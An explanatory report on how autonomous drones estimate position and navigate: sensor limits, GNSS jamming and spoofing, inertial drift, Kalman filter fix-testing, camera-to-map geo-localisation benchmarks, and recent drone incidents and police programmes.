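# Safety and reliability of autonomous drones that use AI for geo-localisation, patrol and navigation

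## What an autonomous drone does for itself and where it can go wrong

An autonomous drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that does some of a pilot's work itself, such as working out where it is and choosing which way to go next. In *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (2024), Sheh, Geappen and Harriss distinguish autonomy from automation. An automated machine follows instructions fixed in advance and can depart from them only in simple ways, such as stopping at an obstacle, while an autonomous one acts on its own sensing and computation. Most working drones combine the two.

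Police forces, security firms, search teams, parcel companies and inspectors of bridges and power lines all fly autonomous drones. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast of more than one million commercial drones in the United States by the end of 2025 and 1.18 million by 2029. The forecast covers every drone that businesses, researchers and teachers fly, whether or not a person steers it.

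### The control loop

Whatever the job, the drone repeats the same loop from take-off to landing. It reads its sensors and uses the readings to estimate its position, speed and heading. It interprets the scene by labelling pixels as, for example, a wall, a road or a person. It then chooses a path, steers along it by changing the speed of its motors, and starts again with new readings. If part of this loop stops working, the drone should switch to a simpler fallback, such as hovering, landing or flying home.

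*A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which separate software modules for perception, localisation, planning and control pass messages to one another. Learned models, which are trained on examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, are used mostly in perception, where they find the landing marker, person or obstacle in an image. Conventional flight-control software such as PX4 and ArduPilot still does most of the steering.

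For the innermost step, keeping the aircraft's rotation under control, most real drones still use a PID controller, according to *AgiPIX* (2026), a paper on indoor inspection drones, because it is robust and easy to tune. Let $e$ be the gap between the rotation rate the drone should have and the rate its gyroscopes measure. The controller then applies the correction

$$u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

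The $K_p$ term corrects more strongly as the error grows, the $K_i$ term gradually removes an error that persists, and the $K_d$ term damps the overshoot. An engineer picks these three constants and can explain what each one does. An image detector has millions of constants, set by training, and nobody can go through them one by one.

Designs differ in which parts of the software are learned and which are conventional. *FLYINGTRUST* (2025), a benchmark for drone navigation, sorts them by the blocks that neural networks replace. Some use a network for perception alone. Others also use one for local planning, so the drone chooses its next waypoint directly from an image without building a map. The most fully learned designs use a single end-to-end system to turn sensor input into control output. A common compromise is to put learned parts inside a conventional safety or control layer.

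Time matters as much as accuracy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a weakness in the classical loop of perceiving and planning. By the end of a long cycle, the scene may have changed and the drone's uncertainty about its own position may have grown. A drone flying at 15 metres per second with a half-second cycle travels 7.5 metres before it acts on what it saw. The survey recommends that each module pass on its uncertainty along with its best estimate. Otherwise, an early mistake passes through the later steps uncorrected, because the controller receives only a target position and an estimate of the current one. If that estimate is 40 metres off, even a very good controller will hold the drone 40 metres from its target.

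### What each sensor misses

A satellite receiver computes its position from the timed radio signals of navigation satellites (GNSS is the general name, GPS the American system). It needs a fairly open sky and does not detect the surroundings, so a drone with a perfect satellite position can still hit a wall. Motion sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) measure acceleration and rotation hundreds of times a second, but they have no outside reference. An accelerometer gives the same reading in flight at a steady speed as in a hover, so the drone has to track its movement by adding up small changes from a known start, and small errors accumulate along the way.

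The learned models get most of their input from the camera. It needs light and does badly in fog and glare. A single frame contains no scale, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. A thermal camera records heat radiation and therefore works in the dark, but a person at the same temperature as the ground behind them disappears from the image. Venkat and Anjali (2026) note in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* that one drone found 38 of 42 people hidden under forest canopy in 17 field experiments by combining thermal images along its path, but that it depended on bodies being warmer than their surroundings.

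Lidar measures distance well by day or night by timing the return of laser pulses. It cannot read a sign or tell a red jacket from a green one. Rain and fog scatter the light, glass and still water may return none of it, and lidar can miss a thin wire that lies between two beams.

A barometer estimates height from air pressure. Near the ground, pressure drops by only about 12 pascals per metre, so a modest change in the weather shifts the reading by several metres. The reading is also relative to the take-off point, so a drone that holds its barometric height perfectly can still fly into rising ground.

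Carrying several sensors helps to the extent that their blind spots differ. Fog degrades the camera and the lidar together.

### One patrol flight, from dock to return

American police forces call their version "drone as first responder". According to Karp (2026), in *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, a force places drones around its territory, often on rooftops. When an emergency call comes in, one flies itself to the scene and sends live video to a command centre, ideally before any officer arrives. Some carry licence-plate readers or thermal cameras. Sterling Heights, Michigan, has three docks and can get a drone into the air in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026).

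Suppose the call comes at eleven at night: someone is climbing the fence by the south gate of a warehouse.

A drone receives its job as an address or, in newer experimental designs, as a sentence in ordinary language. In one of these designs, *PEACE* (2026), a large language model turns the request into a plan, and separate software rejects any plan that breaks the required format or a mission rule. The software would reject a plan to enter forbidden airspace if a rule covers it. But if the model misread the request and sent the drone to the wrong gate, the plan would still pass as long as it obeyed every rule.

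A drone crossing a city can lose its satellite position to jamming. If it matches its camera view to a map instead, it may mistake one roof for a similar one, and once it accepts that false position, it flies smoothly to the wrong place. Errors can also affect its height and route. A crane put up last week is on no map, and at night the camera may detect the crane's warning lamp but miss its arm.

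Over the warehouse, the detector marks a person by the fence. This may be the intruder, the night guard or a shrub, and a wrong identification goes straight to an officer's screen. The detector can also miss an intruder lying still under a hedge, leading the operator to mistake the empty screen for an all-clear. A planner like *PEACE* assumes that the scene stays as it was at planning time, so it detects that a target has walked away only when a step of the plan fails.

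When the radio link drops, the drone has to switch to a fallback, and two layers of software may each have a timer for this. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), a study of small-drone software, gives the example of an autopilot that reacts after 60 seconds without a signal and a mission program above it that reacts after 20, which gives the mission program time to recover first. If the two numbers were swapped, the autopilot would take over before the mission program had tried anything. The study also warns that a failsafe can itself behave wrongly and cause a new failure. Even a failsafe that works correctly can be a bad choice, since a drone flying straight home at a height that was safe on the way out may hit a crane.

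### Three kinds of harm

These errors can hurt people in quite different ways, and a safeguard against one harm may do nothing about another.

The most obvious risk is a crash that hits people or property. At the end of June 2026, a New York police drone fell near a World Cup fan zone in Brooklyn and its battery caught fire on the pavement. sUAS News' *Drone as first responder?* (2026) contrasted the crash with the manufacturer's promise of "zero-failure security". The police described a malfunction, which could mean a motor fault or a software fault. An Amazon delivery drone also hit a Michigan home after dropping off a package, as Jackson (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone slams into Michigan roof*.

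A mid-air collision with a drone endangers the people in the other aircraft, who may never see it coming. In July 2026 a drone struck a Los Angeles police helicopter during a brush fire, and the helicopter had to land at Van Nuys Airport. Police1's *Drone crashes into LAPD helicopter as first responders fight brush fire* (2026) reports minor damage and no injuries. Any drone can hit an aircraft, but autonomy changes who or what must keep the drone clear.

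A drone can fly flawlessly and still cause harm if people act on a wrong report from it. Officers may stop the wrong man, or searchers may spend the last of the daylight checking a rock. Venkat and Anjali describe a test in which two researchers, Manzini and Murphy, ran a detector over 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84% of the people in a standard set of mountain-search photographs. On the real footage it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. A parachute or a geofence (a boundary that the software will not let the drone cross) would not have prevented these errors.

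### Flight beyond the pilot's sight

For most of the history of small drones, a person on the ground guarded against many of these problems by watching the drone. According to GAO, current US rules require the operator to keep the drone in view well enough to know its location, altitude and direction of flight, and to watch the airspace for other traffic and hazards. In flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), nobody on the ground can see the drone directly. A drone that an officer sends across a city from a desk is almost always flying BVLOS.

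In the United States such flights need special permission, usually a waiver. A rule to make them routine was still under federal review in early December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Permission has become much easier to get. In *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Lipton (2026) counted over 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies with waivers by February 2026. The FAA issued more of these waivers between April 2025 and that date than in the previous seven years together. The FAA's own list has 1,600 entries, but it lists waivers, and an agency can have more than one (the Boulder police in Colorado appear twice). Not every agency with a waiver is running a programme yet.

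Losing direct sight of the drone matters even when a remote operator has a screen, because nearly everything on that screen comes from the drone. If the drone has accepted a false position fix, its icon on the operator's map is wrong by the same amount. A person in the street would see at once, without relying on the drone's sensors, that it was over the school and not the warehouse.

Automation can hide trouble from a pilot in other ways. Sheh and colleagues describe a drone that compensates for wind by itself. The pilot commands slow forward flight and sees the drone moving slowly, but because it is pushing into a strong headwind, it is close to its maximum airspeed. A sharp manoeuvre may then cause a loss of control. Operators also have less attention for each drone when they oversee several at once. Keith Kauffman of Flock Safety, which sells police drone systems, described this arrangement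 to Karp as "One person, one butt in the seat, multiple drones in multiple locations."

Technology has to take over from people in watching for other aircraft. Most of the waivers GAO examined rely on a receiver for ADS-B, the signal many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position. Gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to carry the transmitter, and some police and military flights may switch it off.

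### How to read a reliability figure

An unsupervised drone depends heavily on its learned components being right, and a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how often they will fail in flight. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on the future of drone computing, notes that 99.9% accuracy is good enough for a recommendation system but could be catastrophic in flight control. At ten judgements a second, a system with that accuracy would make about one error every 100 seconds.

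Recall and the false-alarm rate are better measures for detectors. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. The false-alarm rate is how often it reports a target that is not there, and studies of aerial images often count it per frame. Suppose a test set of 200 frames shows 50 people in total, and the detector makes 60 marks, 40 on different people and 20 on shrubs and rocks. Its recall is 40/50, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 20/200, or 0.1 per frame. On video at one frame a second, that rate means six false marks a minute, although several may be on the same shrub.

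The two numbers need to be read together, because every detector gives each mark a score, and an operator can raise recall by accepting lower scores, which also produces more false alarms. The figures also depend on the counting rule, so a stricter or looser rule would give different figures for the same detector. Venkat and Anjali count a hit when the mark falls inside the box that a human labeller drew round a person, widened by 1.5 pixels on each side, and they do not count a second mark on the same person as a false alarm.

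A detector's test score also depends on where the test frames came from. Frames that a drone takes seconds apart are nearly identical, so if the makers of a data set split its frames at random into training and test sets, the detector is tested on near-copies of its training images and its score is too high. Held-out evaluation means testing on places or flights that are absent from the training data. Suppose the detector from the example is now tested on another 200 frames, from a valley it has never seen, with 50 people in them. It finds 20 of the people and makes 40 false marks. Recall has halved to 40% and the false-alarm rate has doubled to 0.2 per frame, with no change to the software.

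A detector can find far fewer people when it is tested on recordings that were not used to train it. Venkat and Anjali grouped a public set of 2,898 thermal frames into 39 recording blocks, all of which had frames in both the published training set and the published test set. On the published split, their detector found 32.7% of the people, with 0.11 false alarms per frame. When they held out whole blocks, it found 12.3%, with 0.18 false alarms per frame. They rightly call the comparison exploratory, since they inferred the blocks from the frame numbering and had tuned one setting on frames from some of the blocks they later held out. Their detector was also very small, with 46,000 parameters. YOLO11n, a standard detector with 2.6 million parameters, found 54.5% of the people when they trained it on some of the blocks and tested it on the others.

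## Position from satellites and motion sensors

Most outdoor drones estimate their position using a satellite receiver and motion sensors. The receiver is accurate to a few metres, but it can lose its signal or pick up a false one. The motion sensors keep working wherever the drone goes, but their errors grow every second.

### How a satellite receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time at which the signal left it. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. With a perfect clock, three such distances would be enough to work out a position. A small receiver has a cheap clock, though, and an error of one microsecond puts every distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and needs at least four satellites. For satellite $i$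 at position $s_i$, the measured distance is

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position, $c$ the speed of light and $b$ the clock error.

Satellite positioning works very well in the open. According to *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024), from the Finnish transport and communications agency Traficom, GPS in Finland is accurate to about 1–3 metres with professional equipment and typically to about 5 metres with consumer devices. Errors can also reach hundreds of metres. For ordinary users on the ground, the usual cause is the surroundings, not deliberate interference.

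A receiver in a street between tall buildings has only a strip of sky above it, so it may have too few satellites for a fix. Even with four, if they all lie roughly along the line of the street, the receiver can estimate the drone's position along the street fairly well but its distance from the walls rather badly.

Reflections are worse, because the receiver still produces a position, which may be wrong. Suppose a tower blocks the direct signal from one satellite, but the same signal reaches the receiver after bouncing off a glass front opposite and travelling 60 metres further. The receiver then overestimates its distance to that satellite by 60 metres, which shifts the computed position. With plenty of satellites in view, the receiver can check whether the distances agree and discard an outlier, but this works poorly when several of the signals are reflections.

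Traficom adds that large momentary errors are most common when a device is just starting to pick up satellites. A police drone that must leave its dock within seconds of a call needs a receiver that is already running.

Jamming blocks the satellite signal, which is very weak by the time it reaches the ground, with stronger radio noise. The receiver loses its position, and the flight software can detect the loss at once. Jamming can affect a drone even when nobody is targeting it. Traficom regularly finds small jammers that drivers carry in their vehicles to hide their location. These can block reception within tens to hundreds of metres, so a drone following such a car at low height could also lose satellite reception.

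Spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver compute a normal-looking but wrong position. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, ranks spoofing as a greater safety risk than jamming because crews notice it later and sometimes get no warning in the cockpit. The difference matters even more for a drone, which has no pilot on board to check its position by eye. Jamming leaves the drone without a position, while spoofing and signal reflections can give it a false one.

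### How common interference has become

The best long-term data on GPS signal loss come from airliners. Using data recorded by the aircraft, IATA counted 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 and 57.1 in 2025. Most of the rise came by 2024, when the rate was 56.1, but the 2025 figure is provisional and may rise as late data arrive.

Crews report interference much less often than signal loss is recorded. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) gives 0.54 reports of jamming and 0.21 of spoofing per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024, at most one-fiftieth of the recorded rate of signal loss. Some of those losses will have had other causes, but reporting can also fall as interference becomes common. Finland's Traficom changed its criteria in May 2024 because interference was so frequent that reporting every incident added nothing, and the Finnish totals then fell. Aviación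 al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) gives a 67% rise in reported jamming and a 193% rise in reported spoofing since 2023, but these figures are a more reliable guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

Interference is heaviest around conflict zones and the Baltic. A monitoring station in Poland recorded long disruptions on all satellite bands on about 70% of days in May and June 2026, though not necessarily all day, according to Galka Reczko's *Phones, drones and ships running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland* (2026). Separate measurements in Pomerania, in northern Poland, found almost 90 hours of disruption in July, or about 12% of the month (20% by another method of counting). *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026), by the airline associations IATA and ALTA, describes a significant increase in signal loss since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama,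 Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

These airliner figures don't carry over directly to drones, because exposure depends on height. Over flat ground, the horizon is about 4 kilometres away for a phone in someone's hand, 39 kilometres for a drone at 120 metres and 357 kilometres for an airliner at 10 kilometres, and an aircraft can receive a ground transmitter's noise from roughly that far. Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) reports that interference reaches aircraft over southern and central Finland around the clock, while terrain, trees and buildings keep it from most users on the ground. It adds that drones may have trouble further inland than people on the ground do. Baltic Sentinel's *Russian GPS jamming near Kaliningrad disrupts Lithuanian coast* reports that civil drones in Lithuania have crashed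 or flown out of control near the sea.

Traficom recommends receivers that use several satellite systems and frequencies, which can keep working when there is interference on one of them. In Poland, such a receiver would have helped on the days when interference affected only one band, which made up between 12% and almost 30% of days with interference over the summer. It would have done little on the far more numerous days when every band failed.

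Satellite receivers do not always recover as soon as jamming stops. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that airborne receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Airliner receivers differ from those on small drones, but many small drones cannot stay in the air that long.

### Motion sensors and their drift

When a drone loses its satellite fix, it can still track its movement by adding up accelerations to get its speed, and speeds to get the distance travelled.

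Suppose the accelerometer has a small constant error, or bias, $b$. After a time $t$ the speed is wrong by $bt$. The position error is the sum of all those speed errors:

$$\int_0^t b\,\tau\,d\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

If a drone loses its satellite signal and its accelerometer has a bias of 0.02 m/s², about a five-hundredth of gravity, its position estimate is off by 1 metre after 10 seconds, 36 metres after 60 seconds and 900 metres after five minutes. Doubling the length of the outage quadruples the error.

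Gyroscope errors add to the position error. To find its acceleration, the drone has to subtract gravity from the accelerometer reading, so it needs to know which way is down. A tilt error of only 0.12 degrees leaves enough gravity in the sideways reading to produce the same 0.02 m/s². If a gyroscope bias keeps the tilt error growing, the position error grows with the cube of time. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second adds about 62 metres in the first minute.

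Autopilots correct these errors continuously while they have good outside readings. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), a report by several universities for the FAA, explains that the flight software relies on the motion sensors over intervals from milliseconds to several seconds and uses the slower sources mainly to remove long-term drift. It notes that an uncorrected accelerometer bias of 0.1 m/s² has led to position errors of tens of metres. Outside interference can also affect motion sensors. In one experiment the report cites, sound from a nearby speaker disturbed a small drone's gyroscope so badly that the drone lost control within twelve seconds.

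### Adding a camera

Visual-inertial odometry slows the drift by using a camera to track the ground. The software picks out distinct points in each image, such as the corner of a roof or a mark on a road, and finds them again in the next. It then computes the camera movement that would explain how the points shifted. The motion sensors measure movement between frames and supply the scale that the images lack.

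Measuring motion against something fixed lets the software correct for accelerometer bias. If the bias makes the computed speed creep up while the ground goes past at a steady rate, the software can estimate the bias and subtract it. The position error then grows roughly with the distance flown instead of the square of the time. With an illustrative drift of 1% of distance, a drone flying at 10 metres per second would be about 6 metres out after one minute and 30 metres out after five, compared with 36 and 900 metres using the motion sensors alone.

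The position estimate still drifts because each frame-to-frame estimate contains a small error, and the errors add up. Heading errors are a particular problem, since an error of one degree pushes the estimate 17 metres sideways for each kilometre flown. The error keeps growing until an absolute position fix corrects it, which is the starting point of *SASGeo* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026), a proposal for drone positioning without satellites.

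The method also depends on the camera finding points that stay put:

- Over open water, the visible points are waves and glints, which move by themselves.
- In darkness, the image has few usable points, and a longer exposure smears those it has.
- Fresh snow, sand and a freshly painted flat roof may offer nothing to track.
- In a fast turn the image blurs, and points leave the frame before the software has found them twice.

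The scale can gradually go wrong on a long straight leg at constant speed, because the accelerometer supplies it only while the drone speeds up, slows down or turns. A common remedy is a laser that measures height above the ground.

When the camera has nothing to track, the drone relies on its motion sensors, and its position error again grows with the square of time. A 20-second river crossing is usually survivable, because an accelerometer bias of 0.02 m/s² adds 4 metres of error in that time. A long leg over a lake at night is riskier because the error has more time to grow.

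### How the filter combines the sources

The autopilot still has to weight each source. The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the drone's state and a measure of its uncertainty. Both ArduPilot and PX4 use a version of it.

The filter works in two steps. First it predicts: it moves the old position forward using the motion sensors and increases the uncertainty, because those sensors drift. Then, when a fix arrives, it corrects the prediction by moving it part of the way towards the fix. The share depends on the two uncertainties. With a predicted uncertainty $P$ and a fix uncertainty $R$, both as variances (standard deviations squared), the share is

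$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

If the prediction is uncertain by 15 metres in each horizontal direction and the fix by 5, then $P$ is 225, $R$ is 25 and $K$ is 0.9. The filter therefore moves its estimate 90% of the way from the prediction to the fix, and the estimate's uncertainty drops to a little under 5 metres.

Before correcting anything, the filter tests the fix. It takes the disagreement between the fix and the prediction, squares it, and divides by the variance that it would expect if both were sound. In the general form that ASSURE gives, $r$ is the list of disagreements and $S$ their expected covariance:

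$$g = r^{\top} S^{-1} r$$

In the example, $S$ is 225 + 25 = 250 in each direction, and a fix 40 metres from the prediction scores 1,600/250 = 6.4. When the uncertainty figures are right, 95% of sound fixes in two dimensions score below 5.99, so the filter rejects this one. It will also reject about one sound fix in twenty, which does little harm when new fixes arrive every second.

If the satellites drop out for long enough, the uncertainty in the prediction grows to 40 metres. With a bias of 0.02 m/s² and no camera, the actual error reaches 40 metres in 63 seconds. When the uncertainty is 40 metres, the expected variance is 1,600 + 25 = 1,625. A fix that is 90 metres off then scores 8,100/1,625, or about 5.0, and the filter accepts it.

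| Uncertainty in the prediction | Largest disagreement that passes | Share of the way the estimate moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 17 m | 50% |
| 15 m | 39 m | 90% |
| 40 m | 99 m | 98% |
| 100 m | 245 m | 99.8% |

These figures assume a fix uncertainty of 5 metres. The test is weakest after a long outage, when the filter will accept almost any fix and move its position estimate almost all the way to it. This is sensible if the fix is good, since the estimate may have been drifting for a minute and badly need correcting. But the first fix after an outage is also more likely than most to be wrong, because the drone may be leaving a jammed area where a spoofer is still active, or coming out from between tall buildings that reflect half its satellite signals.

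Accepting a false fix does its worst harm afterwards, when the filter rejects correct ones. Once the filter has accepted the fix that was 90 metres from its prediction, its estimate moves 89 metres and its uncertainty shrinks to 5 metres. If the old prediction was right, a correct fix arriving a moment later lies 89 metres from the new estimate and scores about 158, so the filter rejects it. It keeps rejecting correct fixes until its uncertainty has grown large again. A designer can make the filter restart after a long run of rejections, but it will then also accept a false signal that lasts long enough.

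The test also depends on the filter's uncertainty figures, which come partly from settings that an engineer chose. If the real drift is faster than those settings allow for, the figures will be too low after an outage, and the filter will reject the fixes that would correct it.

False signals that change slowly also get past the test, because the filter compares each fix with a prediction based partly on earlier fixes. If a false position starts at the drone's true position and gradually drifts away, each fix differs only slightly from the prediction, and the estimate follows the false position. ASSURE describes a similar weakness with replayed signals, which are genuine readings from an earlier moment and can keep the differences at their normal size. According to ASSURE's review, ArduPilot and PX4 rely almost entirely on passive tests like this one, and bad sensor data have repeatedly driven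 drones into unsafe states without setting off an alarm.

### Cross-checks

One remedy is to compare the satellite and camera tracks over minutes instead of moment by moment. If a false signal shifts the satellite track sideways by a metre each second, each shift is too small to distinguish from the error in a 5-metre fix. After a minute, though, the two tracks are 60 metres apart, while the camera's track should have drifted by only about 6 metres over 600 metres of flight. This works only if the drone keeps one copy of its odometry that satellite fixes never correct. Otherwise the false signal shifts the camera's track too, and the two tracks agree.

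A second absolute fix is better still, and matching the camera view to a satellite image can provide one without any radio signal. Yuan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SWA-PF*, report position errors below 10 metres by this route. But a map match can also be wrong, so it needs an acceptance test of its own, and Trukhina and Vashkelis propose one that starts from the cost of error. Let $C_F$ be the cost of accepting a false fix and $C_M$ the cost of turning down a good one. The drone should accept a fix only when the probability that it is false is below

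$$\frac{C_M}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a false fix is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the newer rule accepts a fix only when the probability that it is false is at most 5%. The 5% in the Kalman filter's test is the share of good position fixes that the filter rejects at its threshold of 5.99, and the test does not limit how many bad ones it accepts. The newer rule limits the bad ones directly, which is what matters for safety. Its weakness is that the probability has to be calibrated on real flights. Trukhina and Vashkelis have so far tried only a cruder, uncalibrated version on synthetic maps.

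ASSURE's preferred defence adds small random changes to the autopilot's motor commands, then checks that the sensors register the resulting movements. A replayed recording does not contain these movements, so the disagreement score rises above its threshold. The changes make the motors work somewhat harder and the drone wobble slightly. Larger changes are easier to detect but cause more wobble. The evidence comes from a simulated miniature quadrotor whose position readings had noise of about 3 centimetres. Real satellite fixes are wrong by metres, which could easily hide movements that stand out in the simulation. The method would then have to rely on speed or on a more precise sensor.

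A receiver with more than one antenna can also detect spoofing by the direction of the signals, since genuine ones arrive from all over the sky and those from a single spoofer all come from one direction. Europe is adding digital authentication, which lets a receiver check that the navigation message came from the satellite system. According to Grey Dynamics' *Russian Jamming and Spoofing Threatens the Baltics*, the European Commission announced the service in September 2025. Authentication does not protect against jamming, and it only partly protects against replayed genuine signals, which still carry a valid signature.

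These checks help only to the extent that their sources fail independently. Camera odometry and map matching both use the camera, and both perform poorly in some of the same places. Trukhina and Vashkelis expect map matching to be weak over forests, deserts, snow and open water. The ADS-B signals that warn a drone of crewed aircraft also depend on satellite positioning, and IATA lists both missing and false ADS-B reports among the effects of interference. The same interference can therefore disrupt both the drone's own position and its information about nearby traffic.

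On 25 May 2026, 89 drones fell during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival, possibly because of a positioning failure. Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* quotes the operator, SkyMagic, which blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency and said that drones made failsafe landings in response to "compromised positional accuracy". If SkyMagic is right, many aircraft failed together because they depended on the same signal, and flying hundreds of them gave no protection. However, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026) classifies the accident as both a collision with terrain and a data-link event, and the latter would point to the radio link with the ground. Its report is pending and due in the last quarter of 2026, so the cause is not established.

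Show drones are also a poor stand-in for patrol drones, because they fly paths that the operator loads before take-off. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* describes an earlier accident over Melbourne in July 2023. The pilot could see that several of the 500 drones were out of position, but the swarm still set off automatically for the show area. Strong wind caused this accident, and Australian Aviation reports that 427 drones were lost.

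## Matching the camera view to a map

In geo-localisation, software matches a drone's camera picture to a satellite image, aerial photograph or building map with known coordinates, then works out where the drone must have been to take the picture. The usual method turns the picture and every piece of the map into lists of numbers, ranks the map pieces by similarity to the picture, aligns the picture precisely with the best piece, and calculates the drone's position from that alignment.

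### Encoding and ranking

Before the flight, the operator cuts the map of the area into square tiles with known coordinates. A neural network turns each tile into a vector, a list of up to a few thousand numbers. In flight, the same network does this to the camera frame. The software scales every vector to length one and multiplies the frame's vector with each tile's:

$$s = z_{\text{drone}} \cdot z_{\text{tile}}$$

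Each map tile's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the camera frame's vector, so the score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The tile with the highest score is the match. Ranking is quick because the drone carries precomputed tile vectors and computes only one new vector per frame.

Comparing a drone photo with a satellite image pixel by pixel would not work, because the two look so different. *DiffusionUavLoc* (Liu, Ren and Chen, 2025) separates two causes. The drone sees the scene from low down and at a slant, while the satellite looks almost straight down, so the scale differs and different surfaces are hidden. The pictures are also taken on different days, so the trees may have lost their leaves, the light may have changed and cars may have moved.

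The network learns to ignore these differences through contrastive training. Its training data are pairs, each with a drone picture and a satellite tile of the same place. For a batch of $B$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between drone picture $i$ and tile $j$. A common form of the training loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is near 1 when the right tile scores far above all the others, and the loss is then near zero. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which pulls pictures of the same place together and pushes different places apart.

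Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the right tile scores 0.8 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The fraction is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the higher-scoring wrong tile also scored 0.8, the loss would rise to 0.69. If the wrong tiles scored only 0.2 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.003 and the network would learn almost nothing from the batch. Good training therefore needs wrong tiles that look nearly right, and Sample4Geo, an influential network from 2023, is trained on tiles selected for this. *ReLATE* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related loss that also selects the informative pairs, and adds two terms that train the network to name the place and to give the same answer from both views.

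This loss does not depend on distance in metres. A tile 50 metres away and a tile in another city count as equally wrong, and placing the drone accurately within the right tile does not reduce the loss.

The standard score for this stage is Recall@1, the share of test pictures for which the right tile comes first:

$$\text{Recall@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{rank}_i = 1]$$

Here $N$ is the number of test pictures, $\text{rank}_i$ is the rank of the correct tile for picture $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If the correct tile ranks first for 950 of 1,000 pictures, Recall@1 is 95%.

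### From the right tile to a position

A drone that finds the right map tile and takes the tile's centre as its own position can still have a large position error. If the tile is 150 metres across and the drone is equally likely to be anywhere over it, the average error is 57 metres and the maximum, at a corner, is 106 metres. Smaller tiles reduce the error, but each shows less ground, so more of them look alike.

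The camera angle adds another error. If a drone is 100 metres up and its camera points 30 degrees below the horizon, the centre of its view is 173 metres ahead. Even if the network matches that patch of ground perfectly, the drone is not above it.

The alignment step deals with both. Ye, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *DECO*, describe the usual procedure. The software picks out distinct points in the drone picture and on the map, such as the corner of a roof or the end of a white line, and pairs those that look alike. Each map point has known coordinates, and a height map supplies its elevation, so every pair ties a pixel in the picture to a point in the real world. The software then looks for the camera position and direction that would make all these points appear where the picture shows them. With $p_k$ the pixel, $X_k$ the matching point in the world, and $\pi$ the projection through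 the lens, it minimises

$$\sum_k \lVert p_k - \pi(R X_k + t)\rVert^2$$

over the camera's rotation $R$ and translation $t$, which together give its position.

Most of the pairs are usually wrong. In the urban scenes Ye and colleagues tested, often only 10% to 25% agreed with the final position. The software therefore picks a few pairs at random, computes a position from them, counts how many other pairs fit that position to within four pixels, and repeats this up to 2,000 times. If 20% of the pairs are right, three random ones will all be right 0.8% of the time, or about 16 times in 2,000 tries. The positions from those tries fit far more pairs than the others do, unless the picture looks so much like the wrong tile that many wrong pairs agree with one another.

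Alignment can also correct the ranking. In *Unifying UAV Cross-View Geo-Localization via 3D Geometric Perception*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a rough 3D model from several drone frames and render it from above, so that it looks more like a satellite image. Their system retrieves the ten most similar tiles, aligns each with the model separately, and selects one based on how much of the model it covers and how close it lies to the model's centre. A tile initially ranked third can therefore still be chosen, but alignment cannot recover the right tile if it is not among the ten.

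### University-1652 and SUES-200

Two public test sets have been the main benchmarks for this work for several years. University-1652, published by Zheng, Wei and Yang in 2020, pairs drone views with satellite images and tests the search from drone to satellite and back. SUES-200 followed in 2023 and added four flight heights, from 150 to 300 metres, so researchers could see how scale affects the match.

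Networks improved quickly on both University-1652 and SUES-200. Early ones reduced the whole image to one vector and lost its layout. LPN, from 2021, divided the image into square rings around the centre and compared them ring by ring, which works well when the camera points straight down but poorly when it is tilted. FSRA, from 2022, learned which regions to match. In tests by Jiang and colleagues on University-1652, Recall@1 from drone to satellite was 82.3% for FSRA, 92.7% for Sample4Geo, 95.0% for the 2025 network QDFL and 95.4% for their own network, ReLATE. On SUES-200, several networks score about 98%.

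These scores are weaker evidence of performance in flight than they seem. The University-1652 files that Jiang and colleagues used contain at most 1,652 satellite images, so each drone picture has at most that many candidate matches. A drone searching a circle of 6 kilometres' radius, divided into 100-metre squares, would have about 11,300 candidates.

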